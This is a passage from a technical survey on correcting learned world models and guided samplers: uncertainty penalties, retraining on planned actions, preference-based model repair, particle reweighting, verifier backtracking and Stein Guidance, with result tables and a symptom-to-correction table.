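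The main drawback of pessimism is that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A better measure of uncertainty does not remove this drawback. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with two slot-machine arms. The data cover only the first arm, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as large for the second arm, so with a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always pulls the first arm, even if the second pays out more often.

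Their alternative, NEUBAY, trains an agent to do well on average across 100 plausible models and to adapt as it observes real rewards. In the slot-machine example, the agent briefly tries the second arm and then settles on the better one. This works when a trial risks only a small loss. If the first trial could cause a loss of 100, the agent might learn about the danger only by incurring that loss.

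NEUBAY still uses uncertainty, but to decide when to end an imagined rollout. Many of its rollouts last hundreds of steps, which reduces the influence of the learned value at the end. With γ = 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues tightened the uncertainty threshold to the 90th percentile of the dataset, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the agent overestimated values.

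With a penalty added, NEUBAY's average score was 80.4 at λ = 0.2, 73.1 at λ = 1 and 57.4 at λ = 5. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY was weaker overall on datasets with narrow coverage, and on maze tasks for a simulated ant it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic model-based method.

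The right λ is hard to find without real trials. Ni and colleagues tuned their settings using performance in the true environment, as researchers commonly do, but someone with only recorded data cannot. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single λ with a set of policies ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, though someone still has to choose among them.

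The gap between imagined and achieved reward is not a reliable way to choose λ either. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a stronger penalty narrowed this gap for a four-legged robot but also lowered the imagined reward. A penalty that made the robot stand still could close the gap completely.

An ensemble can take too much compute to train, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes for diffusion models. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalised policies perform worse.

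### Retraining where the planner goes

Retraining can remove model errors that a penalty leaves in place, but it needs data on the actions the planner prefers. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra et al., 2025) proposes two ways to get this data. Its planner follows the gradient of the predicted distance to a goal, which is much faster than the cross-entropy method but can lead to actions unlike any in the training data.

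*Online world modelling* plans a route between the start and end of a recorded trajectory, executes the plan in a simulator, and trains the model on the states the simulator produces. *Adversarial world modelling* needs no simulator. It slightly changes a recorded state and action in the direction that most increases the model's error, but still trains the model to predict the original next state. This makes the predictions smoother, so the planner's gradients are more useful.

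The table gives success rates for the world model DINO-WM with a gradient-based planner. The planner either executes one complete plan or replans along the way.

| Model | PushT, one plan | PushT, replanning | PointMaze, one plan | PointMaze, replanning | Wall, one plan | Wall, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 76% | 24% | 68% | 10% | 80% |
| Online | 52% | 76% | 14% | 88% | 18% | 80% |
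| Adversarial | 82% | 92% | 70% | 94% | 34% | 94% |

Adversarial training helped in every column of the results table. With replanning, it matched or beat what the original model achieved with the cross-entropy method, in about a tenth of the time. Online training helped much less. On PushT, it removed the original model's extra error on planned actions but did not improve gradient-based planning.

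Retraining can also make a planner worse. With the cross-entropy method and a single plan, online training raised success on PushT from 78% to 90% but lowered it on PointMaze from 90% to 62%. Adversarial training improved gradient-based planning on a task of pushing small particles into place, but slightly worsened the cross-entropy method's results. It also trains the model to predict the same result for slightly different actions, which could blur a real difference, such as the one between touching a cup and just missing it.

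The simulator took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds to run 25 steps, compared with 0.03 seconds for the world model. At 4.5 seconds each, the 1,920 simulated plans for the Wall task would take about 2.4 hours if run one at a time. Parthasarathy and colleagues used four B200 graphics processors for online training and up to eight for adversarial training. On a real robot, online training would also require executing plans that exploit the model's errors, and some of those plans could cause damage. When real trials are limited, CURE's certificate can direct them to the actions with the least support.

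### Repairing a model from preferences

Sometimes nobody can collect more data, but people can still see that a forecast is impossible. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use comparisons between imagined trajectories to train the world model itself. An annotator sees two short segments and picks the more physically realistic one. If the model gives the segments log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the training loss treats the probability of choosing the first as

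1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

Training makes the segment that annotators prefer more likely under the model, so annotators have to judge which segment is more realistic. Suppose one imagined agent reaches a goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another walks around the wall in seven. An annotator who judges task success may prefer the first, and training on that preference would reinforce the model's error.

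RENEW starts more of its comparisons from states where an ensemble disagrees. The researchers tested it on mazes with 1,600 labels:

| Maze size | Correct transitions before | Comparisons from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, comparisons from random states increased the model's error, while RENEW reduced it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random comparisons can overwrite dynamics the model had already learned correctly.

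Collecting real transitions is probably better than collecting labels wherever it is possible, because training from scratch took about a million labels to match 1,000 real transitions. All the labels also came from a program with access to the true dynamics, and human annotators would make mistakes. The study measured prediction error and uncertainty, but did not test whether a planner makes better choices.

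Preference training is best suited to correcting predictions of impossible events. It is unlikely to teach a model that a loss occurs 10% of the time instead of 7%, because outcomes with and without the loss both look realistic. If annotators favour whatever looks most typical, training could even make the model predict rare but real outcomes less often.

### Reweighting samples

A system that cannot change its model can still reweight its samples. In a guided diffusion sampler, this usually means running a population of half-finished samples, called *particles*. At regular intervals, the sampler gives each particle a weight based on its estimated soft value, then draws a new population in proportion to the weights, copying promising particles and dropping poor ones.

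If a few weights are much larger than the rest, most of the population contributes almost nothing. The *effective sample size* measures this:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

Suppose four particles have soft values of 0, 0, 1 and 3. Exponentiating these values gives weights of 1, 1, 2.7 and 20.1. The ESS is 24.8² / 412.8, or about 1.5, so the four particles carry about as much information as one and a half equally weighted ones. On average, 81% of the next population would be copies of the fourth particle. Halving the soft values raises the ESS to 2.7, but changes the target distribution by giving the reward less weight.

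A high ESS does not show that the samples are good, because the ESS can be highest when the sampler has missed the most important outcome. For sample B from earlier, eight draws usually miss the rare endpoint with the high reward, so all the weights are equal and the ESS is 8, the maximum. If one draw lands on that endpoint, the ESS falls to almost 1.

Like the discriminator correction, reweighting cannot restore an outcome that the model never generates, because there is no sample of it to weight. An average discriminator weight below 1 could reveal that outcomes are missing, but particle samplers usually rescale their weights to sum to 1, which removes that sign.

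Combining gradient guidance with reweighting can count the reward twice, once when the gradient steers the particles and again when the weights select among them. The correction is to multiply each weight by the ratio of the particle's original probability to its probability under guidance. *VGAS* (Kim, 2026) leaves this factor out and shows that the result is still approximately a tilted distribution, but with a stronger reward. If guidance and selection each apply the reward at full strength, a sample with a reward 2 points higher is favoured by a factor of e⁴ (about 55) instead of e² (about 7.4).

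*VGAS* also adjusts how strongly it selects at each step. The spread of rewards among particles varies several-fold during generation, so a fixed setting would make selection too weak at some steps and too strong at others. The method achieves high rewards on DNA, protein and molecule design, but selection still makes the final samples less varied.

### Backtracking when value estimates are wrong

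The weights are only as accurate as the value estimates used to compute them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in these estimates build up when a language model is guided by a *process verifier*, a network that scores unfinished text. The ideal score is the average exponentiated reward of the possible completions, and its logarithm is the soft value.

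In their example, a model writes sequences of the letters a, b and c, and the reward rules out any sequence with a c. The correct sampler therefore chooses a and b equally often. Suppose the verifier overrates text ending in a by 10%. A sampler that writes one letter at a time then chooses a 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance, the share of probability in the wrong place over whole sequences, grows with length:

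| Letters | Probability in the wrong place |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

VGB lets the sampler delete its last letter. At each move, the weight of adding a letter is the model's probability for that letter times the verifier's score for the extended text. The weight of deleting the last letter is the verifier's score for the current text. Half the time, the sampler stays where it is.

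If the verifier scores an unfinished text too high, the sampler enters it too often but also backs out too often. These errors cancel in the finished sequences if the final reward is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB comes as close as desired to the correct distribution if every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the truth. When the scores are accurate only on average, they prove the weaker result that VGB rarely gives a typical correct answer far too little probability.

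Backtracking takes extra computation. The proven running time grows with the cube of the sequence length, though a refinement reduces this to the square. The version used in the experiments saves time by stopping at the first complete sequence, a shortcut the proof does not cover. When generating test cases for Python code, this version came closer to the correct distribution of lengths than the one-way sampler did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but it did no better on the distribution of data types.

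VGB corrects the verifier, not the language model, so it cannot supply an answer that the model never generates.

### Correcting complete paths

Particle methods can also become less accurate as the number of guided steps grows, even when the value estimates are reasonable. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which the distribution of a final sample is wrong by an amount proportional to n/N, where n is the number of guided steps and N is the number of particles. Going from 50 steps to 200 therefore requires about four times as many particles for the same accuracy.

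The error grows because each round of copying adds random variation and leaves more particles with the same ancestors. Rescaling the weights turns part of this variation into bias. The proof covers a sampler that draws a new population after every step. It shows that the problem can occur, but not that every reward causes it.

Stein Guidance avoids copying by generating each path independently. At each step, it draws one random noise vector and forms two candidates, one by adding the noise and the other by subtracting it. If their estimated exponentiated values are 3 and 1, it picks the first with 75% probability. Over many small steps, these choices move the sample in the direction that raises the soft value, without requiring a gradient.

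The average of the two values, 2 in this case, also estimates what the current state's value should have been. At each step, the method divides this average by the value it had assigned to the current state, and it multiplies these ratios along the path to get a weight R. It then generates another complete path, computes its weight R′, and switches to it with probability R′/R, or always if R′ is larger than R. A path with a weight of 0.5 would replace one with a weight of 2 in 25% of cases.

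Zhu and colleagues prove that the error falls faster than any fixed power of the number of proposed replacements, and that this rate does not worsen as the number of guided steps grows. Their proof requires the estimated values to stay within fixed positive limits and not curve too sharply. As with VGB, the final reward must be exact.

In one test, they steered a policy for a simulated hopping robot towards actions that a critic rated highly. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of critic scores and its target, at three strengths of guidance:

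| Method | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein Guidance before correcting paths | 0.217 | 0.280 | 0.404 |
| Stein Guidance with 32 complete paths | 0.031 | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| The same, with 8 candidates per step | 0.043 | 0.094 | 0.151 |
| DAS, a particle method with 32 particles | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.136 |

Correcting complete paths produced most of the gain, and adding candidates at each step did not help. Larger candidate pools reduce random noise but leave systematic errors in the value estimates. The test measures agreement with the critic, not real reward. If the critic overrates an action, a more accurate sampler will choose that action more reliably.

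Stein Guidance also scored higher than three other methods on 40 image prompts, but it used more computation. It generated 11 complete paths per image with two candidates per step, while the others used four particles or candidates.

### Replanning after each observation

Replanning after a push can help more than retraining the model, even though the robot can't undo the push. In the results of Parthasarathy and colleagues above, replanning raised the original model's success rate on the Wall task from 10% to 80%, while adversarial training without replanning reached 34%.

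Replanning requires computation at every decision, which leaves less time for each plan, and this can matter. With a simpler gradient method, replanning lowered the adversarial model's success on Wall from 32% to 14%, with each plan using 100 optimisation steps instead of 300. Distant goals also remained difficult. On PushT, when the goal was 50 steps away, the original model succeeded 16% of the time and the adversarial model 26%, even with replanning after every action.

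Replanning works only if the next observation reveals the mistake while a good action is still available. A car that needs 40 metres to stop can't avoid an obstacle by braking if its model first predicts the obstacle at 30 metres, however often it replans. In the A/B example, the agent observes the loss of 100 only after incurring it.

Sometimes observations never correct the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. Replanning with the same false model would not have stopped the car. When an action could cause irreversible harm, the check has to come beforehand, through a penalty, a warning threshold or a fixed rule that stops the agent.

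### From symptom to correction

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction to try |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes fall outside the predicted ranges too often | The predicted spread is too narrow | Recalibrate on held-out data, separately for each prediction distance |
| The model generates every outcome, but in the wrong proportions | Wrong probabilities | Reweight the samples, for example with a discriminator |
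| A real outcome never appears in hundreds of samples | Mode dropping | Repair the first denoising step if distillation removed the outcome; otherwise retrain on data that include it |
| More search raises predicted reward but lowers achieved reward | Model exploitation | Reduce the search budget or add a penalty, then retrain on the planner's actions |
| The planner rejects options that do well in trials | The penalty is too large | Lower λ or collect data on those options |
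| Forecasts are accurate, but search makes the learned values too high | The value function overrates actions that the agent never tries | Use the minimum over several value functions |
| Forecasts are accurate on recorded actions but not on planned ones | Thin support | Execute planned actions and retrain, starting with those that have the least support |
| Objects pass through walls, and nobody can collect more data | Errors in the learned dynamics | Retrain from comparisons of physical realism |
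| Guided samples have high rewards but look nearly identical | Too few draws in the value estimate | Damp the reward, or pick the best of several unguided samples |
| The effective sample size is close to 1 | A few particles have almost all the weight | Improve the guidance or use more particles |
| Accuracy falls as the number of guided steps rises | Repeated copying of particles | Add particles, or generate independent paths and correct them at the end |
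| Longer texts drift further from the target distribution | Small verifier errors add up | Allow backtracking, with an exact final reward |
| Long plans fail, but their first few steps go as predicted | Prediction errors grow with distance | Replan sooner |
| The agent discovers the error only after causing harm | Replanning comes too late | Block the action in advance unless the forecast passes a check |
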